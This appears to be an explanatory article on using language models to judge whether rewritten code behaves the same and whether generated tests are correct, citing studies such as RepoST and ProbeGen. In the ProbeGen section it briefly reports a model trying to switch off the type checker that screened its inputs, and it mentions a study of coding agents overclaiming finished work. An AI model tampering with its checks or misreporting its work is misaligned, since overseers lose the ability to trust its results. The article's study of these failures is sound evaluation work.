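# Using a language model to judge whether rewritten code behaves the same and whether generated tests are correct, and checking the judge against human labels

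## The two questions and why a language model is asked to answer them

Programmers often rewrite working code to make it faster, easier to read or able to run somewhere new. The rewritten code should behave the same as the original. Programmers also write tests, which are short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and check the outputs. Large language models (LLMs) now do both jobs for thousands of functions at a time, and people don't have time to read all the results. So the people who build these systems often use an LLM to check the results too. They show this model, called an LLM judge, the code before and after a change and ask whether the two versions behave the same, or they show it a function with its tests and ask whether the tests check the right thing.

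Both questions have right answers, but no general method finds them. The existing partial methods mostly require running the code, which is often impractical.

### One function, two rewrites, three tests

The following Python function takes a list of whole numbers and returns the `n` highest, highest first. It is the original function.

```python
def top(scores, n):
    return sorted(scores, reverse=True)[:n]
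```

Here are two rewritten functions that might replace it.

```python
import heapq

def top_a(scores, n):
    return heapq.nlargest(n, scores)

def top_b(scores, n):
    return sorted(scores)[-n:][::-1]
```

The first calls a standard library routine. The second sorts from lowest to highest, takes the last `n` items and reverses them. Given `[7, 3, 9]` and `n = 2`, all three functions return `[9, 7]`. `top_b` is wrong only when `n = 0`. The original then correctly returns an empty list, but `top_b` returns all three scores, because minus zero is zero and a slice from position zero is the whole list.

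`top_a` also differs from the original when `n = -1`. The original returns `[9, 7]`, an accident of how Python slices lists, and `top_a` returns an empty list. This difference matters only if −1 is a legitimate request. Asking for the top −1 scores makes no sense, so it is reasonable to exclude negative numbers and call `top_a` a faithful rewrite.

Two programs are functionally equivalent if they give the same observable results on every valid input. Anyone using this definition has to state which results count as observable and which inputs count as valid. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) defines equivalence briefly, as identical outputs for all valid inputs. For changes to Java programs, *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) defines observable results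 as return values, printed output, exceptions and externally visible changes of state, as seen by other code that calls the program's public methods.

Mature tools make mistakes of the `top_b` kind too. One bug that Gheyi and colleagues collected comes from IntelliJ IDEA, a widely used Java editor. The original program read the first element of an empty array only if a certain condition was true, and it was false. The editor's automatic rewrite moved that read into the arguments of a new method. Java evaluates arguments before it enters a method, so the rewritten program crashed where the original had printed "ok". Experienced IntelliJ developers did not understand the bug report at first.

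Now for the tests. Each takes one of the functions above as `f`.

```python
def test_two(f):
    assert f([7, 3, 9], 2) == [9, 7]

def test_zero(f):
    assert f([7, 3, 9], 0) == []

def test_negative(f):
    assert f([7, 3, 9], -1) == [9, 7]
```

A test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right. In these tests it is the expected value on the right-hand side, but a second implementation can also serve as one. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a partial function from a sequence of inputs and observations to true or false. The function is partial because most oracles return no result for most behaviour. The oracle problem is that, for many programs, nobody knows the right output in advance.

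A sound test is one that no correct implementation fails. `test_two` and `test_zero` are sound. `test_negative` is not, because `top_a` behaves as intended and still fails it; the test's author probably ran the original and copied down the result. A strong test is one that incorrect implementations fail. `test_zero` catches the mistake in `top_b`, but `test_two` is too weak to catch it. A sound test can be weak. For example, a test that calls the function and asserts nothing about the result fails no correct implementation, but it catches little besides crashes.

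Papers use these terms differently. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) defines soundness in the same way, relative to a class of programs that must all pass, and adds that a failure therefore proves a program faulty, while a pass certifies nothing. *TOGLL* (Hossain and Dwyer, 2024) uses "correct" for roughly what "sound" means here, and uses "strong" in the same sense. Barr and colleagues nearly reverse the terms. Their "sound" oracle accepts only right behaviour, and their "complete" oracle never rejects right behaviour, so a sound test here matches their "complete" oracle.

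### What running code can and cannot settle

No procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. For any program P, we can write one function that returns 0 and another that runs P, discards its output and then returns 0. The two functions are equivalent exactly when P finishes. A procedure that decided equivalence for every pair could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Rice's theorem, from 1951, extends the result to every property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

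This rules out a method that works for every pair of programs, but it still allows proofs for particular pairs, and many pairs are easy. A language model is also a procedure, so no improvement in models will produce a judge that is right about every pair.

Even though real inputs are finite, there can be too many for a computer to try them all. A function of two 64-bit integers has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion runs a second, the check would take roughly 10^22 years.

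The remaining option is to run both programs on some inputs. A single valid input on which they differ proves them non-equivalent. A runnable test that exhibits such a difference is a witness test, and `test_zero` is one for `top` and `top_b`. Agreement on a thousand inputs doesn't prove equivalence, because the programs may differ on the next one. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (Allamanis and Yin, 2025) gives a sense of how often tests miss a difference. Its system, ProbeGen, has a language model read two implementations and propose inputs that might separate them, then runs both on those inputs. Allamanis and Yin applied it to model-written solutions for a Python benchmark whose unit tests other researchers had used to score models. Of the solutions that had passed those tests, 24% differed from the reference solution, or 18.7% after a correction for errors in filtering out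 irrelevant differences. The solutions came from prompts that asked for diversity, mistakes included, so ordinary code would probably differ less often.

The filtering is necessary because not every difference in output matters. Two of the solutions counted occurrences of a string, ignoring case, and ProbeGen generated an input on which they differed, a pair of Greek capital sigmas. One solution lowercased the whole text at once, which gives the final sigma its special word-ending form, and the other lowercased each letter separately, which does not. Allamanis and Yin remark that this difference may be irrelevant in a student exercise but significant in software for several countries. Running the code reveals the difference, but someone still has to decide whether the input was valid.

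The same asymmetry applies when execution is used to check a judge. *Functional Entropy* (2026) notes of its own validation that running programs on finitely many inputs can expose pairs the judge wrongly called equivalent. It cannot expose pairs the judge wrongly called different, because matching outputs on those inputs do not prove that two programs are equivalent.

### Why the original often will not run

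The obvious way to compare the original and rewritten functions is to run both, since even one-sided evidence is better than none. This takes a second for a self-contained function like `top`. A typical function on GitHub, where programmers publish their projects, is harder to run because it belongs to a repository with hundreds of other functions, imports particular versions of packages, and may call a paid web service or query a database.

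Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *RAT*, built an agent that tries to install whatever a repository needs and sorted its failures on Python projects. Some tests could not reach an outside service because they lacked network access, credentials or a local server. Others failed after a successful installation because of a missing system library, an incompatible binary or an assumption about hardware. *SetupX* (2026) also reports version conflicts. A setup agent repeatedly failed to set up one project, acme, whose optional parts depend on tightly coupled versions of the machine-learning libraries TensorFlow and JAX.

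Setting up a repository to run its tests is getting easier. Huang and colleagues measure the share of a repository's working tests that pass in the new environment. On Python, their agent's score rose from 63.2% with the model DeepSeek-V3 to 86.8% with GPT-5.2. *EnvPilot* (2026) reports 75% on a different benchmark, where a language model judged whether each setup had worked. But setup still takes much more time and computation than a single prompt, and a better model cannot supply a missing password. With DeepSeek-V3, the agent of Huang and colleagues needed about 24 minutes and 420,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per repository.

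### RepoST, the running example

A system called RepoST shows both questions at work. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *REPOST*, wanted a large collection of real GitHub functions with runnable tests, for training and evaluating models that write code. They avoided building whole repositories by moving each function into a script of its own. The steps run in this order:

1. They sampled Python repositories and extracted functions, at most 30 from each, leaving out those whose keywords pointed to graphics processors or cloud services. For the training set this gave 17,448 functions from 851 repositories, and for the evaluation set 1,043 functions from 139.
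2. For each function, a language model combined the function and the repository code it depends on into one stand-alone script, with as little editing as possible. Where the function used an external service or a file, the model wrote a mock, a stand-in that returns made-up data.
3. The model wrote tests. They contain inputs but no expected outputs. Each test runs a new implementation and the copied function on the same input and compares the results, so the copy is the oracle.
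4. The pipeline put an exact duplicate of the copy in the place of the new implementation and ran the script. Everything should pass. If something failed, a model debugged the script, and scripts that still failed after a fixed number of rounds dropped out.
5. A model added tests until they exercised at least 80% of the function's branches for the training set and 100% for the evaluation set.
6. Two final checks followed, one on whether the copy still behaves like the GitHub function and one on whether the tests are correct.

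The last step, which uses the LLM judge, left 7,415 training functions and 296 evaluation functions. To check equivalence, Xie and colleagues first compared abstract syntax trees, which represent the structure of code without its layout. The trees of the function bodies matched for 81.7% of the resulting dataset. The evaluation set includes only functions whose trees matched. For the training set, they also kept functions whose trees differed if GPT-4o judged that the behaviour was the same. If the 81.7% holds for the training set, about 1,350 of its functions were kept on the basis of GPT-4o's judgment. Xie and colleagues did not run the original functions, since the reason for a rewrite could be that a package would not install. There was no similar tree comparison for the tests, so GPT-4o's judgment decided that check for both sets.

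Matching syntax trees are strong evidence that rewritten code behaves the same, but slightly weaker than they seem, because a function with an unchanged body can still call changed helpers. In one of RepoST's worked examples, the function asks an OpenAI model whether a question is explicit or implicit. The mock model returns "explicit" whenever that word appears in the prompt, and the mock prompt template always contains it. All twelve test inputs therefore get the same score, and an implementation that mishandled the answer "implicit" would pass.

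Mughal and Bilal (2026), in a review titled *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, argue that one should ask what evidence supports any such verdict, since "LLM-as-a-judge" describes how a verdict is produced and not why anyone should trust it. In RepoST, the support for a test result is the copy of the code that was tested. Where the copy's syntax tree differs from the original's, the support for the copy is the judgment of a model that read both versions but ran neither.

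Mistakes in the two checks cause different problems. In evaluation, a model sees the original repository and writes the missing function, and its score is the share of attempts that pass every test. In training, the attempts that pass become examples to learn from. If the equivalence check accepts a copy that behaves differently from the GitHub function, a model that writes exactly what the repository needs fails, and an attempt with the same fault as the copy enters the training data as correct. If the check on the tests accepts an unsound test, good attempts fail and scores are too low. If it accepts a weak test, bad attempts pass, so scores are too high and buggy code enters the training data.

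The totals do not show any of this. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet together produced a passing solution for 3,606 of the 7,415 training functions. The rest may have been too hard or may have had tests that reject correct answers, and the total does not distinguish between the two. Training on RepoST's data still raised the model Qwen2.5-Coder's score on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, by 5.5 percentage points, so any errors the checks let in did not cancel the benefit.

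### Two ways to be wrong

Comparing a judge's verdicts with reference labels shows how often the judge errs. The labels come from human raters or from running code. For either question, the comparison has four possible outcomes.

| | Reference label: equivalent, or tests correct | Reference label: not |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge answers yes** | correct acceptance | false acceptance |
| **Judge answers no** | false rejection | correct rejection |

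A judge that accepts `top_b` commits a false acceptance. If negative numbers are not valid inputs, a judge that rejects `top_a` because of what happens at −1 commits a false rejection. In a pipeline like RepoST, a false rejection loses one usable function. With 17,448 candidates, that is acceptable unless the judge keeps rejecting the same kind of code and the dataset ends up without it. A false acceptance, however, stays in the data. For someone who keeps whatever the judge accepts, the most important number is therefore the precision of acceptance, the share of accepted items that really are equivalent or correct. This precision depends on both the judge and the base rate, the share of good items in the original pool.

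If acceptance is the "positive" outcome, a false acceptance is a false positive and a false rejection is a false negative. Sun and colleagues use the terms this way, and so does *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), where a false negative is correct code that the model rejects, for instance over a requirement that nobody had stated. Gheyi and colleagues instead treat a bug as the positive, so a judge that accepts a faulty rewrite produces a false negative. All 226 items in their benchmark are bugs, so their accuracy figure is the share of bugs caught and does not measure how often the same models would reject a good rewrite. Hossain and Dwyer use "false positive" for a generated test that fails on correct code, which is an unsound test rather than an error by the judge. A low false positive rate can therefore mean that a judge rarely accepts bad code or that it rarely rejects good code,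 depending on the paper.

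## Judging a rewritten function

The first step in judging a rewritten function is to write down what counts as "the same" behavior. Ordinary tools can then settle most cases without a model. For the rest, the evaluator asks the model a precise question and requires it to support its answer with something a computer can run.

### Decide what counts as the same

For a function like `top`, "the same behaviour" can mean returning the same list for every valid input. Larger programs need a wider definition, such as the one for Java from Gheyi and colleagues, which also covers printed output, exceptions (the errors that interrupt a program) and changes of state. Their definition excludes methods that exist in only one version, and counts a rewrite that no longer compiles as changed behaviour because nobody can run it.

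The IntelliJ IDEA bug from the previous section shows how much these choices matter. In the variant below, the condition and the array have become parameters.

```java
// original
void show(boolean c, Object[] x) {
    if (c) System.out.println(x[0]);
    else   System.out.println("ok");
}

// rewritten
void show(boolean c, Object[] x) {
    print(c, x[0]);
}
void print(boolean c, Object first) {
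    if (c) System.out.println(first);
    else   System.out.println("ok");
}
```

When `c` is false and the array is empty, the original prints "ok", but the rewritten version throws an exception because it reads `x[0]` before it calls `print`. If the array has at least one element, the two versions print the same thing. If `c` is true and the array is empty, both throw.

The right verdict therefore depends on the callers. If they always pass a non-empty array, the rewrite is faithful, but neither the judge nor a human rater can determine that from these lines alone. A definition of equivalence that compared only return values would miss the fault, because neither version returns anything.

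Researchers also have to decide which differences to tolerate. In ProbeGen, the counterexample search from the previous section, Allamanis and Yin treat two decimal numbers as equal if they are very close, and they treat all exceptions as equal, whatever their type. Under the definition of Gheyi and colleagues, a rewrite that throws a different exception has changed its behaviour. Ignoring exception types makes sense for programming exercises, while comparing them makes sense for a library whose users catch particular exceptions. The same pair of functions can be equivalent in one study and not in the other, so a judge's score means little without the study's definition of equivalence.

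### Settle what needs no judge

The cheapest check compares syntax trees. In Python it takes two lines.

```python
import ast

def same_tree(a, b):
    return ast.dump(ast.parse(a)) == ast.dump(ast.parse(b))
```

Comparing the parsed code ignores comments and spacing but not names, constants or documentation strings. The parsed versions match in 81.7% of RepoST's final examples, so this check can show that most pairs behave the same, apart from any changes in the helpers. A mismatch doesn't show that the behavior differs, because renaming one local variable is enough to cause it.

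Xie and colleagues also check whether the rewriting model has dropped any code. They regenerate a script if the target function is missing, if its copy of the function is more than 20 tokens shorter than the original, or if the whole script is more than 50 tokens shorter than the code it should contain.

The next step is to compile the rewrite, if the language has a compiler. A rewrite that fails to compile doesn't need to go to a language model. Gheyi and colleagues collected 226 faulty rewrites, and the Java compiler rejects 185 of them. Language models miss some of these 185. In one case the NetBeans editor removed a variable and left the expression `(flag ? 1 : 2).byteValue()`. The variable had held an `Integer`, an object with methods, but the bare expression is an `int`, which has none. GPT-5.4 accepted this rewrite in all five runs, on the mistaken ground that Java would convert the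 number to an object. The smaller model GPT-OSS-20B correctly rejected it all five times.

If both versions can be run, the next step is to run them. Passing the project's own tests is weak evidence of equivalence, since earlier research cited by Gheyi and colleagues found that many test suites barely exercise the methods that developers refactor. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) compared original and rewritten programs by fuzzing, or running both on many machine-generated inputs. Even for the stronger models, Qwen-2.5, Olmo-3 and GPT-4o, 19–22% of the rewrites were not equivalent to the originals.

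SafeRefactor, an older tool that does not use a language model, generates tests for the methods that a change affects and runs them on both versions. In the same Java collection, it caught all 41 faulty rewrites that compiled, more than any language model did. But it needs Java 8, and it mishandled five of the compilation errors, in programs that used newer Java features.

Random inputs work only if the tester knows which inputs are valid. Allamanis and Yin tried Hypothesis, a Python library that generates random inputs, with only type annotations to define validity. Hypothesis reported a difference from the reference solution in 72% of the model-written solutions that had passed their unit tests and that it could run. Many of these differences were spurious because they arose on inputs that the solutions were not meant to handle.

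That leaves the judge with pairs whose trees differ, that compile, and whose original either won't run or has run without revealing a difference.

### Write the question down

RepoST's short equivalence prompt starts with a statement that someone revised a Python function so that it can run in isolation. The original function and the complete new script follow. GPT-4o has to give its reasoning and then one of three answers: "same" if the revised function is exactly the same, "yes" if its functionality is the same, and "no" if its functionality is different.

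Splitting acceptance into "same" and "yes" is useful because a program can check "same" answers by comparing syntax trees. If the trees differ, the model has misread the code, and its other answers deserve less trust. The split also keeps unchanged functions out of the "yes" group, so a person sampling that group sees only real rewrites.

The prompt's weak point is that it never defines "functionality". Xie and colleagues gave their human raters the same instruction, but also told them to allow minor differences such as additional sanity checks or different printed text. Suppose a rewritten `top` begins by raising an error if `scores` is not a list. A human rater would accept it, but GPT-4o, which wasn't told to allow such differences, may reasonably reject it. This counts as a false rejection, even though the rater and the model both followed their instructions.

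The prompt also leaves out the original function's helpers. It includes the new helpers and mocks, but without the old helpers to compare, GPT-4o can't tell whether a helper has changed. If most of a function's behaviour is in its helpers, the rewrite could pass because its body looks faithful, even if the helpers behave differently.

Gheyi and colleagues wrote a more explicit prompt. It defines observable behaviour, limits the comparison to public methods that both versions share, and allows a verdict of changed behaviour only if the model can point to a specific difference. Because of this last rule, the model will tend to accept the rewrite in doubtful cases. That suits a warning in a code editor, which people switch off after too many false alarms, but it is the wrong default for a pipeline like RepoST, which keeps everything the judge accepts.

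A prompt for `top` that closes these gaps might read as follows.

```text
Decide whether REWRITTEN can replace ORIGINAL.
Helpers of both versions are included below.

The valid inputs are `scores`, a list of integers, and `n`, an integer that is 0 or more. For these inputs, the rewritten function must return the same list as the original, make the same changes to `scores`, and raise an error exactly when the original does. Its speed, its printed text, and the type and wording of its errors may differ.

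Answer one of:
  different    give one valid input and both results
  equivalent   only after comparing every branch
  cannot tell  name the missing information
```

With this wording, `top_b` fails at `n = 0`, and the case of −1 does not count against `top_a`. The human raters should get exactly the same text. A longer prompt can by itself change verdicts, which a later section covers.

The same prompt wording can help one model and hurt another, so it needs to be tested on the model that will do the judging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,458 items in which humans labelled, yes or no, whether a model's output meets one written requirement. Some of the outputs are long records of coding agents at work. On a sample of these records, telling the judge that the requirement must be strictly and completely met raised one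 model's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points and lowered another's by 9.2. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of "yes" items and the share of "no" items that the judge gets right. When Peng and colleagues put four or five requirements into one call, every model they tested did worse on the coding records, often by more than ten points. Checking a pair of short functions is an easier task, but judging one pair per call is safer if the budget allows it.

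### Make the judge prove a rejection

A model can easily claim that two functions differ, so Gheyi and colleagues required a witness test with every such verdict. They took bug reports filed between 2005 and 2024 about the refactoring tools of Eclipse, NetBeans and IntelliJ IDEA, and reconstructed the program before and after each faulty rewrite. The original programs are 3 to 28 lines long, and the faults cover 47 kinds of refactoring. The set includes 185 rewrites that don't compile and 41 that compile but behave differently. For each of the 41, the researchers supplied a test that passes on the original program and fails on the rewritten one.

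Each model received both programs and chose one of three verdicts: correct, compilation error or behaviour change. If it chose behaviour change, it also had to write a test for JUnit, a standard Java testing library. A script compiled and ran that test against both programs, and a behaviour-change verdict counted as right only if the outcomes differed. The first-run results for five of the models follow, with two comparisons below them.

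| Judge | All 226 bugs | 185 compilation errors | 41 behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 182 (80.5%) | 144 | 38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 212 (93.8%) | 174 | 38 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 214 (94.7%) | 176 | 38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 218 (96.5%) | 178 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 225 (99.6%) | 185 | 40 |
| SafeRefactor (no language model) | 221 (97.8%) | 180 | 41 |
| Always answering "compilation error" | 185 (81.9%) | 185 | 0 |

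The last row shows why a high score in the first column can be misleading. That column measures only recall, the share of bugs that the judge catches. A program that always answered "compilation error" would score 82% and beat GPT-OSS-20B. On the yes-or-no question of whether the two versions are equivalent, a program that always answered no would score 100%.

The 13-point gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-20B comes entirely from compilation errors, which a compiler can find without a language model. Both models judge 38 of the 41 behaviour changes correctly. With so few items, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 81% to 97.5%.

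Models with equal scores can also make different mistakes. Claude 4.6 Sonnet lost its three points through false acceptances, calling three changed programs correct. GPT-OSS-20B recognised all 41 changes but lost its three points because the tests it wrote failed to show them. Over five runs, GPT-5.4 wrongly accepted 10 of 205 rewrites that changed behaviour and GPT-OSS-20B accepted 8 of 205, so both have a false acceptance rate of 4–5% on this kind of bug. That rate is more useful than 93.8% or 80.5% to someone filtering rewritten code.

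To see how often the models reject good code, Gheyi and colleagues added 50 correct refactorings of small machine-generated programs. GPT-5.4 accepted 48 and GPT-OSS-20B accepted 43. These results are less certain than those on the bugs, because the only evidence that the 50 are correct is that they compile and that SafeRefactor found no difference. GPT-5.4 also ran with a higher reasoning setting than in the main test. Both of its false rejections came with a test that did expose a difference, but the tests used reflection, a Java feature that lets code inspect normally hidden parts of a program, and the definition of equivalence does not count differences of that kind.

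The researchers also tested whether trivial edits changed the verdicts. They added something harmless to each original program, such as a comment, an unused variable or an unused import, and left the rewritten program alone. GPT-5.4's score rose from 93.8% to 94.2%, and GPT-OSS-20B's fell from 80.5% to 80.1%. On the rewrites that changed behaviour, GPT-5.4 got one fewer right and GPT-OSS-20B got one more. The verdicts are therefore stable under small edits. This does not rule out memorisation, because the bug reports are public and a model that had seen one would probably still recognise the program with an extra comment in it. Gemini's single error in 226 may therefore partly reflect memorisation.

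### Search for a counterexample

Gheyi and colleagues gave the model one attempt to find a witness, while ProbeGen gives it several. In each round, the model receives both implementations, the inputs already tried and what each implementation returned, then writes a small piece of code that produces new inputs. This is easier than writing a test because the model doesn't have to predict the right output. The search stops when the outputs differ or the budget runs out.

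Allamanis and Yin compared ways of dividing that budget. Further rounds with feedback helped more than extra attempts within a round, though some variety early on kept the model from getting stuck on one idea. They chose a plan that makes three attempts in the first round, follows each with two in the second, and continues each of those six with one in the third and one in the fourth, for at most 3 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 21 calls per pair. On pairs for which at least one search had succeeded, a narrowing plan like this reached a 90% chance of success with about a quarter of the calls that constant branching needed.

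Many of the differences the search finds don't matter, such as what happens when the number of students is negative. ProbeGen therefore uses a second prompt to give a model the task, the inputs and the two outputs, and has it judge whether the difference is important. Without this filter, ProbeGen would have rejected about 43% of the solutions that passed their unit tests, instead of 24%. Allamanis and Yin checked by hand a sample of the counterexamples that remained and judged 77.1% of them valid. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.71. They could see the input and both outputs, so their disagreements were about what the task required.

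A failed search is only mild evidence of equivalence. The ordinary unit tests exposed a fault in roughly one in seven of the solutions for which ProbeGen reported no important difference (the paper's text gives 12.5%, while its table of outcomes implies 15%). For about two fifths of those faulty solutions, the search had found a difference but the filter had dismissed it.

The model's code needs to run in a sandbox, because a judge that can run code can also tamper with its own test. In one run, the model tried and failed to switch off the type checker that screens its inputs.

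A judge's answer of "different" is much more trustworthy when it comes with a witness, an input on which the two versions supposedly behave differently, because anyone can run both versions on that input and compare the outputs. If the outputs match, the rejection has no support and the pair goes back to undecided. A witness can also correct the reference label. Sun and colleagues examined disagreements on human-written programs by hand and found four in which the model had found a real difference and the label was wrong.

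An "equivalent" verdict has no comparable support and still rests on the model's reading of the code. This is a problem for a pipeline that keeps what the judge accepts, because the verdicts that end up in the data can't be checked with a witness. Requiring a witness removes many false rejections, but it reduces false acceptances only if the search finds a difference that the model would otherwise have missed.

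In RepoST's situation, even rejections are harder to check, because the original function often won't run. A script can still partly check a rejection if the judge states an input and predicts the result of each function. The script can run the rewritten function on that input and check the prediction for it.

### One verdict, several, or none

The simplest design is to ask one model for a single verdict. Strong models usually give the same verdict when asked again. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether coding agents had admitted to leaving work unfinished, and ran it eight times on each of 774 cases. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases, though the judge could still be wrong in those cases.

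Majority voting over repeated runs helps when errors are random. If a judge is right about a given pair with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, a majority of three is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. For *p* = 0.9 this is 0.97. For *p* = 0.4 it is 0.35, so voting lowers accuracy on pairs that the judge usually gets wrong. Peng and colleagues found that almost all the gain comes within the first three to five votes, after which only consistent errors remain.

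On the Java bugs, taking the majority of five runs instead of the first run raised accuracy only slightly, from 93.8% to 94.7% with GPT-5.4 and from 80.5% to 81.9% with GPT-OSS-20B. With GPT-5.4, all five runs were right or all five were wrong on 92.5% of the bugs, compared with 64% for GPT-OSS-20B.

Repeated runs are much more useful if each rejection comes with a runnable test meant to show the difference in behaviour, because one working test is enough. A script can discard any test that shows no difference, so no vote is needed. Within three runs, GPT-OSS-20B had produced a working test for all 41 behaviour changes, and GPT-5.4 for 40. A cheap model can therefore detect these particular bugs very well, as long as both versions of the code can be run.

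Temperature controls the randomness of a model's output, and setting it to zero to avoid random variation may make the model a less accurate judge. Gheyi and colleagues tried this once with GPT-5.4. Its score on compilation errors hardly changed, but its score on behaviour changes fell from 38 out of 41 to 24, and 15 of the 17 errors were false acceptances. One run on 41 items can't establish a general rule, but it shows that a setting chosen for reproducibility needs validation like any other.

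A panel of different models can in principle do better than one model asked repeatedly. Suppose three judges each wrongly accept 30% of bad rewrites, their errors are independent, and the panel accepts a rewrite only if all three do. The panel would then wrongly accept 0.3³, or 2.7%, of bad rewrites. It would also reject more good code, since a single judge's rejection is enough.

Real panels fall short of this. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) had six open models judge 492 database queries that the same models had written. A query counted as correct if it gave the same result as a human-written one on ten different databases. Some single judges accepted nearly every correct query but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best unanimous pairs and trios also accepted nearly all the correct queries, but they still accepted a little under 60% of the wrong ones. Panels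 of four or five rejected many more wrong queries but also more correct ones. The choice of models mattered as much as the number. Most of these models had written correct queries for almost every task, so the false acceptance rates are probably based on few wrong queries.

Different judges tend to make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language models on 84 items that another automatic judge had confidently got wrong. Of their 252 verdicts, 218 repeated the error, compared with about 121 expected if the judges erred independently. Peng and colleagues compared the mistakes of three leading models and found a lower average overlap, 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records, but they counted all errors, including many that are close to accidents, rather than only confident ones. Even this overlap is probably higher than chance. If it means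 shared errors as a fraction of all the errors that two models make, independent judges with the same error rates would overlap by about 4–7%. A second model will catch many of the first one's slips, but it is much less likely to catch errors that look convincing.

The Java results fit this. GPT-5.4 missed 14 of the 226 bugs and Claude 4.6 Sonnet missed 12, with only two in common. A rule that flags a rewrite if either model objects would therefore catch more bugs than either model alone, though nobody has measured how many correct rewrites it would also flag.

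Different prompts to one model can take the place of different models. In *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*, Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini assess the same code in several ways, including checking whether it was equivalent to a reference solution, and averaged the scores. On 189 bug fixes with human ratings, the rank correlation with those ratings was 0.35 for a plain prompt and 0.61 for the averaged scores. It rose to 0.78 when they used ten labelled examples to choose the best of 57 possible combinations of prompts. On one set of short Python snippets, the correlations were 0.42 for the plain prompt, 0.58 for the averaged scores and 0.60 for the chosen combination. Combining prompts helped on both sets, but the benefit of choosing among combinations is less certain, because ten examples are very few for ranking 57 candidates and the best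 score may be partly due to chance.

Adding stages to a judge can also make it less accurate. Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026), in *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, tested a three-stage judge meant to pick the correct one of two solutions. One agent assesses each solution, a second splits the assessment into separate claims, and a third checks the claims without seeing the first agent's reasoning. The solution with more surviving claims wins. This judge was right 20.7% of the time, while the same model prompted directly was right 73.4% of the time. The staged judge often checked both solutions with the same questions, so the answers didn't distinguish them and it declared a tie. When Aly and colleagues made it abstain in those cases, its accuracy rose to 36.9% on the half of the comparisons it still answered, far below the directly prompted model's.

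Abstention is more useful when the judge lacks information. For large projects, Gheyi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only the changed lines with a little context, and allowed "unknown" as a verdict. Of 44 refactorings, it accepted 24, reported a behaviour change in 2 and returned "unknown" for 18. Most of the unknowns had a concrete cause, such as a renamed method whose callers were not shown. A search of the repository might find the callers, but running the judge again would not. A pipeline with functions to spare can drop these cases, which loses some good code but adds no errors to the data.

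## Judging generated tests

Tests are harder to judge than rewritten functions because one set of tests can be both unsound and weak. Running the tests resolves much of the question before a model judges them, but only if the evaluator knows which fault each run can expose.

### How generated tests go wrong

The most common fault in generated tests is a wrong expected output, such as `[7, 9]` where `top([7, 3, 9], 2)` should return `[9, 7]`. In *Nexus*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) had a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, write tests from descriptions of programming problems, then traced each faulty test to its cause by hand. On six benchmarks, 80% to 91% of the faulty tests had a wrong expected output, and the rest had an invalid input.

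Those are shares of the faulty tests only, but wrong values were also common overall. When given twenty inputs for each HumanEval problem, the same model predicted 72% of the outputs correctly, but it got every output right for only 16% of the problems. If its mistakes had been spread at random, it would have got every output right for about 0.2% of the problems. The mistakes cluster, presumably because a model that misreads a problem gets many of its outputs wrong. One wrong expected value is therefore a reason to distrust the other tests for the same function.

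RepoST's tests contain no expected values, so they don't have this fault, but they can still include assertions that never fail. In the next three tests, `f` is the original function and `g` is the new implementation.

```python
def test_stub(f, g):
    assert True

def test_in_place(f, g):
    assert f([7, 3, 9]) == g([7, 3, 9])

def test_swallowed(f, g):
    try:
        assert f([7, 3, 9]) == g([7, 3, 9])
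    except AssertionError:
        pass
```

`test_in_place` is a reasonable test for functions that return a result, but if `f` and `g` sort the list in place, both return `None`, and the assertion compares `None` with `None`. `test_swallowed` catches its own failure and continues. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) used four models and four methods to generate 14,320 test files for 895 complex Java functions, and found both stubs and swallowed failures among them. One of the methods, a tool called Panta, produced a stub in 1,073 of its 3,580 attempts.

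A test can also compare printed text, in which case it fails a new implementation that prints "Finished." where the original prints "Done." Whether the test is faulty depends on the definition of observable behaviour. In RepoST it is faulty, because Xie and colleagues exclude printed and logged text on the grounds that a model writing the function can hardly be expected to guess the exact wording.

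A mock that always gives the same reply causes a less visible problem, because even tests with many inputs never exercise the code that handles other replies.

A model that writes tests from the code alone may mistake a bug for the intended behaviour. Suppose a programmer has only `top_b` and asks for tests. With `n = 0`, `top_b` returns every score, so the model may write `assert f([7, 3, 9], 0) == [9, 7, 3]`. The buggy function passes this test and the correct one fails it.

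In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often this happens. They took 145 accepted code changes from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects, and broke the changed code with small automatic edits. They kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed and that some other test could catch. Claude Haiku 4.5 received the code before the change and the broken code after it, wrote a test for the changed lines, and had up to six turns to make it pass. The researchers then ran each test on both the broken and the correct code.

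| On the broken code | On the correct code | What the test does | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| passes | fails | records the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| fails | passes | reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| passes | passes | misses the fault | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
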